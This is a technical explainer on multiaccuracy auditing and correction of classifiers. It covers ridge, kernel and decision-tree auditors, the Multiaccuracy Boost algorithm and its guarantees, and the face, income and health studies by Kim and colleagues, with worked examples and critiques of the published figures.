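Such large values are a problem for least squares, because a single target of 100 adds as much to the sum of squares as 2,500 targets of 2. Kim and colleagues replace the loss with a quadratic approximation wherever the derivative exceeds 10 in size, which makes the derivative linear there. In the Python package Domino, which implements this auditor, the line for label 0 is 100f(x) − 80. It matches the original derivative in value and slope at a score of 0.9 and reaches 20 at a score of 1.

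The target doesn't go to zero when predictions are correct. A score of 0 with label 0 gives +1, and a score of 1 with label 1 gives −1. When a classifier is nearly always right, a fit to this target therefore partly reproduces the labels, which for a gender classifier are gender. This could explain some of the pattern in the first round of faces. It is a good reason to compute the audit value with the residual, as Kim and colleagues do, even when the auditor was trained on a different target.

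They also prove that auditing with this derivative speeds up the correction of the classifier, but the proof assumes a very good fit. Their formal version of the auditor returns h(x) = 0 unless the fit accounts for a required share of the target's average square, which is at least half and often more. Such a fit is plausible when the label is a fixed function of the input, but with noisy labels even the best fit can fall far short. For example, if everyone has a score of 0.8 and a true probability of 0.6, the bias is 0.2, but no function of the input can account for more than a seventh of the average square. The formal auditor would therefore return zero, and the classifier would pass despite the bias.

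### Ridge auditors in software

The R package mcboost fits the plain residual. Its file *R/MCBoost.R* makes ridge regression the default auditor, and *R/AuditorFitters.R* sets the penalty to 0.01 and computes the average of h(x) times the residual. The documentation page *LearnerAuditorFitter* calls this average a "pseudo-correlation", which is a fair name because the average isn't divided by the sizes of h and the residual.

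The package skips the scaling step, so its tolerance isn't equivalent to α in the definition. For a group with a 5% share that the fit matches exactly, γb² reaches the default tolerance of 0.0001 at a bias of about 0.045. With a scaled function, a bias of 0.002 would reach the same tolerance.

A more serious issue is that the default auditor computes the average on the same examples it was fitted to. Multiplying out the closed form shows that for any ridge fit

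average of h · r on the fitting sample = average of h² + λ‖w‖².

The right-hand side can't be negative, and it is positive even for pure noise. A cross-validated version in the same file avoids this by splitting the data into three parts and predicting each part from a fit to the other two. mcboost can rank cases by an "auditor effect", the average size of the auditor's output across rounds of correction.

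Domino searches for subgroups on which a model fails, a task called *slice discovery*. It sets its penalty to 1, but the library it uses sums the squared errors where our formula averages them, so with 1,000 examples this corresponds to λ = 0.001. It compares candidate fits on a held-out tenth of the data. Then it divides each score by the highest score in the batch and assigns inputs whose scaled score is above one half to the slice, so an input's membership can depend on which other inputs are in the batch.

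Domino also differs from Kim and colleagues' method by dropping the sign. It fits the size of the derivative and compares the result with the absolute residual, so it has the same weakness as other unsigned measures. In the earlier rain example, its target averages 2 in cities A, B and C but only 1.25 in D, the one city with a bad forecast.

### The kernel version

A linear auditor can be useless for auditing a linear classifier. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a score, minimizes the log loss. At the minimum, the product of the residual and each feature averages to zero over the training data. If the audit sample comes from the same population, a linear auditor with the same features will find almost nothing. Possible remedies are giving the auditor other features or letting it learn curved functions.

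Long, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) do the latter in *Kernel Multiaccuracy* with a *kernel*, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. In their experiments it is exp(−s‖x − x′‖²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. They choose s by cross-validation to maximise the resulting function's correlation with the errors. Each kernel defines a space of functions, built from weighted sums of similarities to fixed points, and a norm that measures their size. The tests are all the functions in this space with a norm of at most 1.

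This class is infinite, yet the test with the largest audit value, the *witness function*, has a closed form. The derivation takes three steps.

1. In this space, the value of a function c at a point x equals its inner product with the similarity function centred at x: c(x) = ⟨c, k(·, x)⟩.
2. Substitute this into the audit value. Inner products are linear, so the average can move inside, and the audit value of c becomes ⟨c, g⟩ with g(x) = E[ (f(X) − Y) · k(x, X) ]. Here x is fixed, and the average runs over random cases X with labels Y.
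3. Among functions with a norm of at most 1, the inner product with g is largest for the one that points along g, namely g/‖g‖. Its audit value is ‖g‖.

On an audit sample, the witness function is

h(x) = Σᵢ rᵢ k(x, xᵢ) / √( Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢ rⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ).

The numerator adds up the residuals of the audit examples, weighted by their similarity to x, and the denominator scales the function to have norm 1. Long and colleagues define the residual as y − f(x), which flips the sign. With their kernel, the values stay between −1 and 1 without further scaling, because a function's absolute value at x can't exceed its norm times √k(x, x), and both are 1.

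The third step repeats the argument for ridge regression with a large penalty. If the kernel is the ordinary inner product x · x′, the witness function is the linear function in the direction of g, the average of the residual times the features. For other kernels, the solution of ridge regression in the kernel's function space approaches the direction of the witness function as the penalty grows.

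The witness function therefore also favors big groups, as ridge regression with a large penalty does. Long and colleagues describe it as a kernel regression of the model's errors and conclude that the classifier is likely to be wrong where the witness value is high. But a regression estimate of the error at x would divide by the number of nearby examples, and the witness function doesn't. In the earlier example, if similarity is 1 within each group and 0 between them, its value on A is half its value on B, although the bias in A is four times as large. A low value at x can mean either that the scores there are right or that few people are like x. Kernel ridge regression with a small penalty would rank A first again, but its estimates would be noisier, as usual with a small penalty.

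Long and colleagues illustrate the method on two interlocking crescents of points, one for each label, which no straight line can separate. A logistic regression classifies 85% of the points correctly, and most of its mistakes lie where the crescents interlock. On test points, the witness function's values correlate with the errors at 0.828.

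## How does a decision tree find the subgroups?

A decision tree divides the audit sample by a series of yes-or-no questions about the features and assigns each resulting group its average residual. Kim and colleagues used trees when they moved from auditing on faces to auditing on income and health data, where the features are recorded facts about a person. Unlike a weighted sum, a tree can respond to a combination of features that have no effect individually. It also gives a readable description of each group.

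### Growing a tree on the residuals

The standard algorithm is called CART, for classification and regression trees. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the documentation of a widely used Python library, describes its steps. With the residual as the target, they are:

1. Put all the audit examples in one group, called a node.
2. Try every feature and every threshold. Each choice divides the node into the examples at or below the threshold and those above it. A yes-or-no feature allows only one division.
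3. For each division, compute the variance of the residuals within each part and average the two variances, weighted by size. Keep the division with the lowest average.
4. Treat each part as a new node and repeat, until a stopping rule applies.
5. Give each final part, called a *leaf*, the average residual of its examples.

The search is *greedy*, meaning it makes the best split available at each step without considering later splits. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm that always finds the best tree.

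A leaf is the set of inputs that give the same answers to a series of questions, so one can state it as a conjunction of conditions. Let p be a leaf's share of the audit sample and m its average residual. The test function h equals m everywhere in the leaf, so the average of h times the residual there is m · m. Adding up the leaves gives

sample audit value of h = Σ p · m².

The average squared residual is fixed, and it equals this sum plus the average variance within the leaves. Any split that lowers this variance therefore raises the sample audit value by the same amount. If a split divides a node with share p into parts with shares p₁ and p₂ and averages m₁ and m₂, the gain is (p₁p₂/p) · (m₁ − m₂)². The gain is largest when both parts are large and their averages are far apart.

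Leaf averages lie between −1 and 1, so h is a valid test function without scaling. Replacing each average with its sign raises the sample audit value to Σ p · |m|, the most that any test function with one value per leaf can reach. As with ridge regression, both sums are usually positive even for pure noise, so the auditor has to check the result on fresh data.

### Two splits on a hundred applicants

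Suppose a bank audits its loan classifier on 100 applicants and has two facts about each.

| Self-employed | Customer for under two years | Applicants | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 10 | −0.50 |
| yes | no | 10 | −0.10 |
| no | yes | 30 | +0.10 |
| no | no | 50 | +0.06 |

The residuals average zero overall. Splitting on self-employment gives two groups with average residuals of −0.3 and +0.075, so the sample audit value is 0.2 × 0.3² + 0.8 × 0.075² = 0.0225. Splitting on time as a customer gives averages of −0.05 and +0.033, and the value is 0.0017. The tree therefore splits on self-employment first.

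For the second split, dividing the self-employed by their time as customers adds 0.008, while dividing everyone else that way adds 0.0003. If the tree stops after splitting the self-employed, it has three leaves:

| Leaf | Share p | Average residual m | p · m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, customer for under two years | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.0250 |
| Self-employed, customer for two years or more | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.0010 |
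| Not self-employed | 0.80 | +0.075 | 0.0045 |
| All | 1.00 | 0 | 0.0305 |

The worst leaf contains self-employed applicants who have been customers for under two years. Their scores are too low by 0.5 on average. After one split, the bank would have known only that self-employed applicants as a whole had a bias of −0.3.

"Worst" means the largest average residual. The people who are not self-employed come first if the subgroups are ranked by share times bias instead, with 0.06 against 0.05 for the self-employed, because they are eight times as numerous. Both rankings are worth checking.

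### Errors that appear only in combination

Now take two yes-or-no features, A and B, that divide the population into four equal cells with these average residuals:

| | B = no | B = yes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = no | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| A = yes | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This pattern is called XOR, short for "exclusive or". Neither feature alone is correlated with the residual, so a linear fit on A and B gives both a weight of zero at any penalty. A tree of depth 2, which tests at most two conditions per input, can give each cell its own leaf. The audit value is then 0.04 if each leaf outputs its average residual, or 0.2 if it outputs only the sign of that average.

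*Fairness gerrymandering* fits this pattern. In an example from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, race and gender are independent, with half the population in each category, and a classifier gives positive decisions only to black men and white women. Each race and each gender gets positive decisions half the time, but black women and white men never get one. If the labels are coin flips, the residuals average +0.5 for black men and white women and −0.5 for the other two groups. The paper uses linear regression as a practical auditor on real data, but linear regression would find nothing in this example.

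Auditing high and low scores separately, as Kim and colleagues do, solves this particular case. All the black men and white women have a score of 1, so even a constant function detects the bias in their scores. But separate audits don't help if everyone has a score of 0.4 and the true probability is 0.2 in two of the cells and 0.6 in the others. The residuals then follow the table above, and the scores can't be used to tell the cells apart.

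Greedy growth has trouble here too. Splitting first on either A or B leaves both halves with an average of zero, so the first split gains nothing. The full gain of 0.04 comes only with the second split. In a finite sample, some irrelevant feature will probably have a small gain by chance, and the tree will split on that instead. According to *On the Convergence of CART under Sufficient Impurity Decrease Condition* (2023), when the features are numerical, the first split is likely to fall near the edge of a feature's range, which separates only a few examples from the rest.

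*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian, 2024) proves that, when the features are independent and each value is equally likely, the number of examples a greedy tree needs to learn XOR grows exponentially with the number of features. For the best-fitting tree, it grows only logarithmically. Until the greedy tree has split on A or B, both look the same as irrelevant features, so its splits are nearly random. If they were completely random, a path through a depth-5 tree with 20 features would have a 37% chance of using A or B within its first four splits, leaving at least one split for the other. With 200 features, the chance would be 4%.

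Residuals in real data often won't cancel exactly. If one cell had a residual of +0.3 instead of +0.2, splitting on A or B would produce a small gain, which a large enough sample would reveal. More generally, Tan and colleagues show that greedy trees can learn an interaction efficiently when simpler effects lead up to it, each adding at most one new feature. As those simpler effects get weaker, the number of examples the tree needs grows at least as fast as the inverse square of the effect, until it reaches the exponential limit.

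The auditor can also search for pairs of features directly. *Breiman meets Bellman* (2023) shows that greedy splitting solves XOR if it is given the right first split, and *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (2026) describes a method that finds such splits by looking two levels ahead. A linear auditor can find these pairs if it gets the product of each pair as an additional feature. Twenty features have a manageable 190 pairs but 1,140 triples, and the number keeps growing with the size of the combination.

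Linear auditors have an advantage when many features each contribute a little. Ridge regression can combine fifty weakly predictive features, whereas a path through a depth-5 tree can use at most five. Both take little compute to fit, so it makes sense to run both.

### Depth, leaf size and pruning

Each level of questions at most doubles the number of groups, so a tree of depth 5 has at most 2⁵ = 32 leaves, each defined by at most five conditions. Twenty yes-or-no facts can be combined into 496,128 groups with exactly five conditions, and the leaves of a full tree are 32 of these that don't overlap.

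Kim and colleagues limited their trees to depth 5 and used 3,017 audit examples for income and 4,000 for health. A tree of that depth has up to 32 leaves, so each leaf would hold about 94 income examples or 125 health examples if they were spread evenly. A sixth level would halve these numbers. A tree that kept splitting until every leaf held one example would memorize the residuals, and its leaves would describe individuals instead of groups.

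A minimum leaf size prevents this more directly, but it also excludes small groups. In an audit sample of 1,000, a minimum of 50 means that the tree can't isolate a group smaller than 5% of the sample, however large its bias. The tree auditor in mcboost uses the defaults of the R package rpart. *EPI 288 Lecture 5* on RPubs lists these as a minimum of 20 examples to attempt a split and about seven in each leaf, which is few enough for a leaf's average to be extreme by chance.

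*Pruning* means growing a large tree and then removing branches that don't improve the fit enough. Usually, a branch stays only if it reduces the squared error by more than a fixed penalty for each leaf it adds, and cross-validation sets the penalty. Stopping early instead evaluates each split alone, so a rule that requires some minimum gain would stop an XOR tree at its first node. Pruning can keep that first split, even though it doesn't reduce the error by itself, if the tree found splits below it that reduce the error by more than the whole branch's penalty.

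Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, grow trees of depth 5 or less on the signed residuals of medical risk models, and use a statistical test before each split to decide whether to stop early. They select the feature first and the threshold afterwards, to avoid favouring numerical features, which have many more possible thresholds than yes-or-no features. In simulations with 1,000 patients, 4.8% of the trees split when there was no bias to find, and 94% did when the bias was large. The trees recovered interactions less often than single features, even though both features in every simulated interaction also had an effect of their own. An interaction between features without such individual effects would usually fail the test before the first split.

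Strict pruning can miss real subgroups. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson, 2025) simulated a prediction model whose errors depended on two of six features, which made four true subgroups. With 1,000 observations, 69% of the CART trees avoided the irrelevant features, but only 4% also had the right number of leaves. With a stricter method, 95% of the trees avoided the irrelevant features, but only 3% also had the right number of leaves, mostly because the method made too few splits.

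These trees had a harder task than a residual audit, because they fitted the squared errors instead of the signed residuals. In the simulation, a group with a bias of 1 has an average squared error of 5 instead of 4, and the squared errors have a standard deviation of about 5.7 even without any bias. The same bias also shifts the average signed residual by 1, but the signed residuals have a standard deviation of only 2. A tree fitted to them would therefore probably succeed more often, though the trade-off between strict and lenient pruning would remain.

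### What leaf rules are good for

The rule for a leaf describes a group, so no one has to inspect examples and guess what they have in common. Neher and Wolfson audited six models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. One model underestimated the risk for a leaf of 5,013 patients who were treated outside the United States, had a prolonged time to relief, and had no earlier cardiovascular disease. The same model overestimated the risk for a leaf of 5,993 US patients who had no signs of severe heart failure and no damage in certain locations of the heart. Most of the leaves across the six models involved three or more features, so checking one feature at a time would not have isolated these groups.

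The developer can also use a rule to decide where to collect more data. Kim and colleagues point out that additional training data may not help every group if nobody knows which groups the model serves badly. In the loan example, only one applicant in ten is both self-employed and a new customer, so a random sample of 500 would contain about 50. The bank can instead select 500 such applicants from its records before finding out who repaid, because applying the rule doesn't require labels. It can use some to check the bias and others to retrain the classifier.

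These benefits depend on features that people can understand, unlike an autoencoder's. For the income data, Kim and colleagues withheld race and gender from their trees, so a rule could describe those groups only through other features. A rule also doesn't explain the errors it locates. If it picks out new customers, for example, being new may only correlate with whatever the classifier gets wrong.

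### How stable the rules are

The main weakness of leaf rules is that they can change when the sample changes slightly. In *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023) trained a tree on half of their training data about patients with sarcoma, a type of cancer. The tree had four levels and used five features. When they retrained it on all of the training data, it had two levels and used two features. They argue that such changes happen because many different trees fit almost equally well, so a small change in the data can affect which one fits best.

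A change to an early split also affects everything below it, since each later split is chosen using only the examples that reach it. Bertsimas and Digalakis's trees predicted medical outcomes. The residuals of a reasonably good classifier probably contain less signal and more noise than those outcomes, so candidate splits should more often score almost equally well in an audit.

Other evidence is more encouraging, at least for strong effects and shallow trees. *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) reports that a single tree, refitted many times, always used the two strongest features, while most of the others appeared in only some of the refits. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tests a method that fits a tree of at most two levels for each feature of a data set. For 71% of 376 features, all five refits gave the same tree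 structure. This figure somewhat overstates the method's stability, since any two refits shared most of their data and "no split" counted as agreement. But when a rule did recur, its threshold changed little.

Trees that split on different features can still pick out mostly the same people. In the ridge regression example, a business account and a varying income together stood in for self-employment. Suppose a third feature has the same percentages as those two and is likewise independent of the others within each group. A two-level tree will then use two of the three features, and which two it uses will depend on chance. Yet any two of the possible worst leaves share 76% of their members, and nearly everyone in each is self-employed. *Beyond Point Prediction* found something similar in real data. Its single trees varied more in their choice of features than the trees it compared them with,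 but their predictions were about equally stable.

An auditor can measure both kinds of stability by refitting the tree on resampled data. *MOSS* (2025) uses the average proportion of rules that two fits have in common, and the auditor can compute the same proportion for the members of the worst leaves. If the members stay the same while the rules change, the group is probably real but has several possible descriptions. Checking the leaf averages on held-out data, as Neher and Wolfson did with good results, shows whether the bias persists in the groups already found, but not whether another sample would have led to the same groups.

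An auditor can get a more stable tree by giving up some accuracy. Bertsimas and Digalakis fit many trees to resampled data and look for one that resembles the others. Across six medical data sets, choosing the most stable of the best trees instead of the most accurate one improved stability by 38% and reduced a standard measure of predictive accuracy by 4.6%. Averaging many trees is a more common way to deal with instability. In 1,000 simulations by Zhang and colleagues, averaged and sequentially fitted trees always estimated a model's errors more accurately than a single tree did. But an average of hundreds of trees has no single set of leaves to define the subgroups, so the auditor has to go back to ranking inputs and examining the top ones.

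## How is the learned function used to correct the classifier?

If a test function has a positive audit value, lowering the classifier's scores where the function is positive and raising them where it is negative should make the scores more accurate. Kim and colleagues' Multiaccuracy Boost algorithm does this repeatedly. It corrects the classifier's output without changing the classifier itself, so black-box access is enough.

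### The algorithm

Write f₀ for the original classifier and f for the current, partly corrected one. The algorithm uses the same split at 1/2 as the audit, based on f₀, and the two halves stay fixed even if the scores later cross 1/2. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the auditor three times on the current residuals: once on everyone, and once on each half with the residuals outside it set to zero. In theory, every round needs fresh labelled examples.
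2. Compute the audit value of each of the three test functions and keep the function h with the largest.
3. If that value is at most the tolerance α, stop and return f.
4. Otherwise, multiply the odds f(x)/(1 − f(x)) by exp(−η · h(x)) for everyone in the population or half that h came from. Then start again with the new scores.

Here η (eta) is the step size and no longer the fraction of wrong labels. Working with odds keeps every score between 0 and 1.

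Take applicant A from the loan example, who is self-employed and has a score of 0.4 and label 1. Suppose the auditor returns the function that is −1 for the self-employed and 0 for everyone else, and the step size is 1. A's odds are 0.4/0.6 = 0.667. Multiplying them by exp(1) = 2.718 gives 1.812, and the new score is 1.812/2.812 = 0.644. The bank's decision changes from refusing the loan to granting it. The same update applies to the other two self-employed applicants:

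| Applicant | Label | Old score | Old odds | New odds | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.667 | 1.812 | 0.644 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | 0.429 | 1.165 | 0.538 |

The group's bias shrinks from −0.3 to −0.06, and its wrong decisions fall from two to one. The remaining mistake is new, because C now gets a loan and will not repay it. The function h has the same value for all three applicants, so this update can't separate C from the others.

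Multiplying the odds cannot correct a classifier that returns only 0 or 1, because a score of 0 has odds of zero and a score of 1 has infinite odds, and multiplication changes neither. One remedy is to replace these scores with less extreme ones, such as 0.1 and 0.9, before the first round.

### Why the algorithm stops

Kim and colleagues prove in four steps that each update lowers the average log loss by at least a fixed amount. Since the loss can't fall below zero, the number of updates is limited.

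1. In terms of the odds q, the log loss of one input is log(1 + q) − y · log q. Multiplying q by exp(−ηh) therefore lowers it by −ηhy − log(1 − f + f · exp(−ηh)).
2. When ηh lies between −1 and 1, exp(−ηh) is at most 1 − ηh + η²h². Also, −log(1 − u) is at least u. Together these show that the loss falls by at least ηh · (f − y) − η²h².
3. Averaged over the population, the first term is η times the audit value, and the second is at most η². So the average loss falls by at least η · (audit value) − η².
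4. Assume that sample audit values are within α/4 of the population values, and update only if the sample value is at least 3α/4. The population value is then at least α/2. With η = α/4, the loss falls by at least α²/8 − α²/16 = α²/16.

If the initial loss is L, there can be at most 16L/α² updates. For α = 0.05 and L = 0.3, the limit is 16 × 0.3 / 0.0025 = 1,920 updates.

In practice, Kim and colleagues needed far fewer rounds, with 7 and 5 on two sets of faces and 50 on income data, partly because the proof uses tiny steps. With α = 0.05, its step size is 0.0125, which would move applicant A's score from 0.4 to 0.403. A would need 33 such updates to get a loan. For the income data, they used a step size of 1. The proof doesn't cover steps that large, because an audit value never exceeds 1, so the improvement guaranteed in step 3 can't be positive at that step size.

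A sharper calculation shows why large steps can still work. In *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) use the fact that the second derivative of the log loss with respect to the log-odds is at most 1/4, so η²h² in the second step of the proof becomes η²h²/8. With a step size of 2α, each update then lowers the loss by at least α²/2, which reduces the limit from 1,920 rounds to 240.

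If the auditor fits h to the residuals by least squares, using a tree or ridge regression, and doesn't rescale it, the audit value of h on the fitting sample is at least the average of h². A step size of 1 then lowers the loss on that sample by at least 7/8 of the audit value. The loss may fall less on new data, because h partly fits noise.

Confident mistakes are slow to correct, because a small update changes a score by about η · h · f(1 − f), which is close to zero when f is near 0 or 1. Fitting h to the derivative of the log loss, as Kim and colleagues' auditor did on the faces, helps with this. The derivative equals the residual divided by f(1 − f), so the f(1 − f) factors cancel and the score moves by about η times the residual. If the auditor fits the derivative well enough, the loss falls by at least a fixed fraction in each round, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm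 of 1/α.

Software often limits the number of rounds directly. The R package mcboost runs at most five rounds by default, with a step size of 1, according to its mlr-org documentation. A run that stops because it reached the limit has not passed the audit, but continuing until it passes can make the classifier fit noise. Haimovich and colleagues tested a related algorithm on five data sets, fitting 100 trees in each round. With the standard update, held-out error was lowest within two rounds for the three data sets of 2,000 examples or fewer, and around round six for the two with more than 20,000.

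### The do-no-harm theorem

A correction that helps one group might hurt another. Kim and colleagues limit this damage with a theorem they call "do-no-harm". Let S be a subgroup with a share of at least γ, and suppose the auditor tests the indicator of S and its negation. If the tolerance α is at most β · γ for some number β (beta), then the corrected classifier satisfies

new error rate on S ≤ 3 × old error rate on S + 4β.

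The factor of three comes from a count. Suppose 100 members of S all had scores above 1/2 and two of these decisions were wrong, so 98 people have label 1 and two have label 0. Ignoring the tolerance for now, a classifier that passes the audit on this half can't have an average score below the average label, so the 100 new scores must add up to at least 98. If the two people with label 0 have scores of 1, the other 98 scores need to add up to only 96, two less than their maximum. Each new mistake requires a score of 1/2 or less for someone with label 1, which lowers their total by at least half a point. There can therefore be at most four new mistakes, or six including the original two, which is three times the original number.

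The tolerance allows more mistakes because the scores in each half can be too low or too high by up to β per member of S. Each half can therefore add new mistakes on up to a fraction 2β of S, for a total of up to 4β.

This argument holds however the classifier was corrected, as long as the final version passes the audit on both halves. The split by the original decisions is essential because it keeps opposite errors in the two halves from cancelling.

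The guarantee is weak for groups that started with a low error rate, especially small ones. With a tolerance of 0.01, the limits on the new error rate are:

| Subgroup share | β | Old error 0% | Old error 1% | Old error 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 8% | 11% | 38% |
| 20% | 0.05 | 20% | 23% | 50% |
| 5% | 0.20 | 80% | 83% | no limit |

To guarantee a final error rate of at most 5% for a group that has a 5% share and starts with a 1% error rate, the tolerance would have to be 0.00025. With an initial loss of 0.3, the convergence theorem would then allow up to 76.8 million rounds. The theorem also doesn't cover a group whose indicator the auditor can't represent or fails to find, which is a real possibility with ridge regression and greedy trees.

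Kim and colleagues call the bound "very pessimistic" and don't expect errors to increase, because every update lowers the average loss of the people it applies to. The loss can still rise for some of them. In one of their face tests, the error rate for non-black men rose from 0.6% to 3.2%, although the overall error rate fell.

A simpler safeguard is to check the correction on held-out data. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction algorithm that Meta uses on hundreds of its models. The algorithm stops when another round would increase the log loss on held-out examples, and it returns the original classifier if the first round would do so. This protects average performance, but not the performance on any particular group. In a comparison on 120 production models, the correction improved the log loss for 88.7% of them. For about a tenth, however, a standard measure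 of how well the scores separate the two labels fell by 2% or more. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and attributed the declines mostly to engineers' mistakes, such as drawing the training and test sets from different populations.

### How it differs from gradient boosting

Multiaccuracy Boost is similar to *gradient boosting*, a standard way to build an accurate predictor from many simple ones. *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) describes gradient boosting as steepest descent on a loss, in which each step is a function. In each round, gradient boosting fits a simple model, often a small tree, to the direction in which changing the predictions would reduce the loss fastest, then adds a scaled version of that model to the predictor.

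The connection is clearest in log-odds. Multiplying the odds by exp(−ηh) subtracts ηh from their logarithm, so after all the rounds

log-odds of f(x) = log-odds of f₀(x) − η · (sum of the functions h that apply to x).

The derivative of the log loss with respect to the log-odds is f(x) − y, the signed residual. Fitting an auditor to the residual is therefore the same as one round of gradient boosting for the log loss.

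Multiaccuracy Boost differs from gradient boosting mainly in its starting point. Gradient boosting usually starts from a constant and needs enough data to learn the whole task, while Multiaccuracy Boost starts from a classifier that is already fairly good, so a few simple functions and a small audit sample may be enough to correct it. It also audits the two halves separately, and it stops when the audit value is small instead of when the loss stops improving. Kim and colleagues note that standard boosting generally doesn't certify that the result is multiaccurate. This is mostly a matter of when to stop, though, since boosted trees approximately bring the audit value of every tree to zero on the data used for fitting, as Tax and colleagues observe.

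MCGrad extends the split by giving the trees the current score as an additional feature. The trees can then divide the inputs at any score, not just 1/2, which is meant to achieve multicalibration. Each correction changes the scores and therefore the groups they define, so the algorithm has to repeat the whole boosting procedure. On four of the larger public data sets, the best number of repetitions was between 20 and 35.

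### Correcting in one step

Long and colleagues avoid these repetitions by correcting the classifier only once. They replace the score f(x) with f(x) − η · h(x), where h is the witness function from their kernel audit, and set any result below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. To choose η, they try values between 0 and 1 on separate data and use the smallest one that brings the audit value of h within the tolerance.

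They state that one step makes the classifier exactly multiaccurate if the kernel is linear, but that this does not hold for other kernels in general. But even with a linear kernel, one step is guaranteed to work only if M, the matrix of average products of the features, is a multiple of the identity matrix. This means that the average product of any two different features must be zero, and all features must have the same average square.

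In the ridge regression example, group A (5% of the population) has a bias of 0.4 and group B (40%) has a bias of 0.1, but the witness function h is twice as large on B. A correction step that removes the bias in B therefore lowers the scores in A by only 0.05. The step that brings the audit value of h to exactly zero leaves a bias of 0.34 in A and −0.02 in B. The correction then looks complete if judged only by h, but a second audit could still find A, whose indicator has an audit value of 0.017.

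An exact one-step correction exists for linear tests, but it uses least squares without a penalty instead of the witness function. Ye and Li (2026) note in *Multicalibration Boosting* that a linear model can leave residuals uncorrelated with its own features. Fitting such a model to the classifier's residuals and subtracting it from the scores therefore brings the audit value of every linear test to zero on the fitting sample, as long as no score has to be cut off at 0 or 1. In the example, the fit is 0.4 on A and 0.1 on B, so subtracting it removes both biases at once.

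Curved kernels have no such guarantee, but one step may still be enough in practice. Long and colleagues applied a single correction in their experiments on US census data, and in most of them it brought the kernel audit value on test data below their target of 0.01.

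## What have audits of faces, income and health data found?

Kim and colleagues ran four studies in 2018, two on faces, one on incomes and one on health records. In each, they trained a classifier, corrected it using a small audit sample, and compared error rates in demographic groups before and after the correction. They did not give the auditor the attributes that defined these groups, which were race and gender in three studies and age and gender in the fourth.

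In all four studies, the group with the highest error rate improved substantially. The correction can therefore help such a group, but the improvement is only indirect evidence that the audit identified the group. For example, if a classifier labels too many people as men, shifting all its scores towards "woman" will mostly help women without identifying any subgroup.

### Two collections of faces

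Both face studies used the same gender classifier, a neural network trained on more than 200,000 photographs from the CelebA collection. It was 98.4% accurate on new photographs from that collection. The auditor was ridge regression on an autoencoder's features.

The first study used LFW+a, a collection with a similar mix of people to the training data. The second used PPB, Buolamwini and Gebru's photographs of members of parliament. Kim and colleagues audited on 855 of them and tested on the other 415. For comparison, they also retrained the last two layers of the network on the audit sample, which requires access to its inner workings. The error rates on test faces, in percent, were:

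| Collection | Group | Share | Original | Corrected | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a | Everyone | 100 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| LFW+a | Black women | 2.1 | 20.4 | 8.2 | 11.6 |
| LFW+a | Other women | 18.8 | 23.4 | 11.7 | 11.1 |
| LFW+a | Black men | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| LFW+a | Other men | 76.3 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| PPB | Everyone | 100 | 9.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| PPB | Dark-skinned women | 21.4 | 39.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
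| PPB | Dark-skinned men | 25.0 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| PPB | Light-skinned women | 23.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPB | Light-skinned men | 30.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Three of the LFW+a figures here differ from the paper's. The paper lists the shares of black men and non-black women the other way round, which can't be right because black people make up 4.9% of the collection. It also gives the overall error after correction as 4.1%, but the errors for the four subgroups average out to 4.9%.

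That difference reduces the overall improvement on LFW+a from 1.3 points to 0.5. The error rate for women fell from 23.1% to 11.3%, but the rate for men rose from 0.7% to 3.2%, and there were almost four times as many men. On the 6,880 test faces, the classifier made about 170 fewer mistakes on women and 136 more on men. Predicting "woman" more often for all faces would produce the same pattern. Comparing the correction with simply changing the cutoff would show how much of the improvement depends on the audit.

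The trade-off was much better on PPB, where the rates correspond to 28 fewer mistakes on women and only three more on men. Among the 88 or so dark-skinned women, mistakes fell from 35 to 11. But 40 of the original 41 mistakes were women misclassified as men, so a general shift toward classifying faces as female could explain some of this improvement too.

The PPB study changed both the kind of photograph and the mix of people. The classifier's error rate had already risen from 1.6% on CelebA to 5.4% on LFW+a, despite their similar demographics, so some of its mistakes probably came from unfamiliar photographs. A correction fitted to 855 PPB faces can adapt both to the new collection and to a neglected group. Kim and colleagues suggest that their method could be a lightweight way to adapt a classifier to new data.

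Retraining made nine mistakes on PPB, against 16 for the correction. It was also better overall on LFW+a, mostly because it worsened results for men less, though the correction did better on black women. When Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller audit samples, the gap narrowed and the correction sometimes did better. An outside auditor usually can't retrain the network, so the share of retraining's overall improvement that the correction achieved without access to the network matters more. That share was more than three quarters on PPB but less than a third on LFW+a.

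### What the face auditor had to work with

An auditor can only find errors that can be described using its features, so Kim and colleagues compared the autoencoder's features with those from the classifier's last two layers. Those layers seemed a plausible choice because they might better preserve the information that matters for recognizing gender.

On PPB, the error rate for dark-skinned women after correction was 12.5% with the autoencoder, 13.6% with the last layer and 17.0% with the second-to-last. The paper's suggested explanation is that the classifier's layers may contain less information about features such as skin colour. But the autoencoder's lead is small, since these rates correspond to 11, 12 and 15 mistakes. On LFW+a, the autoencoder seems to be the best overall only because its error rate is incorrectly given as 4.1%. At 4.9%, it ties with the last layer and is behind the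 second-to-last, at 4.5%. The autoencoder had the lowest error rate for women and the highest for men.

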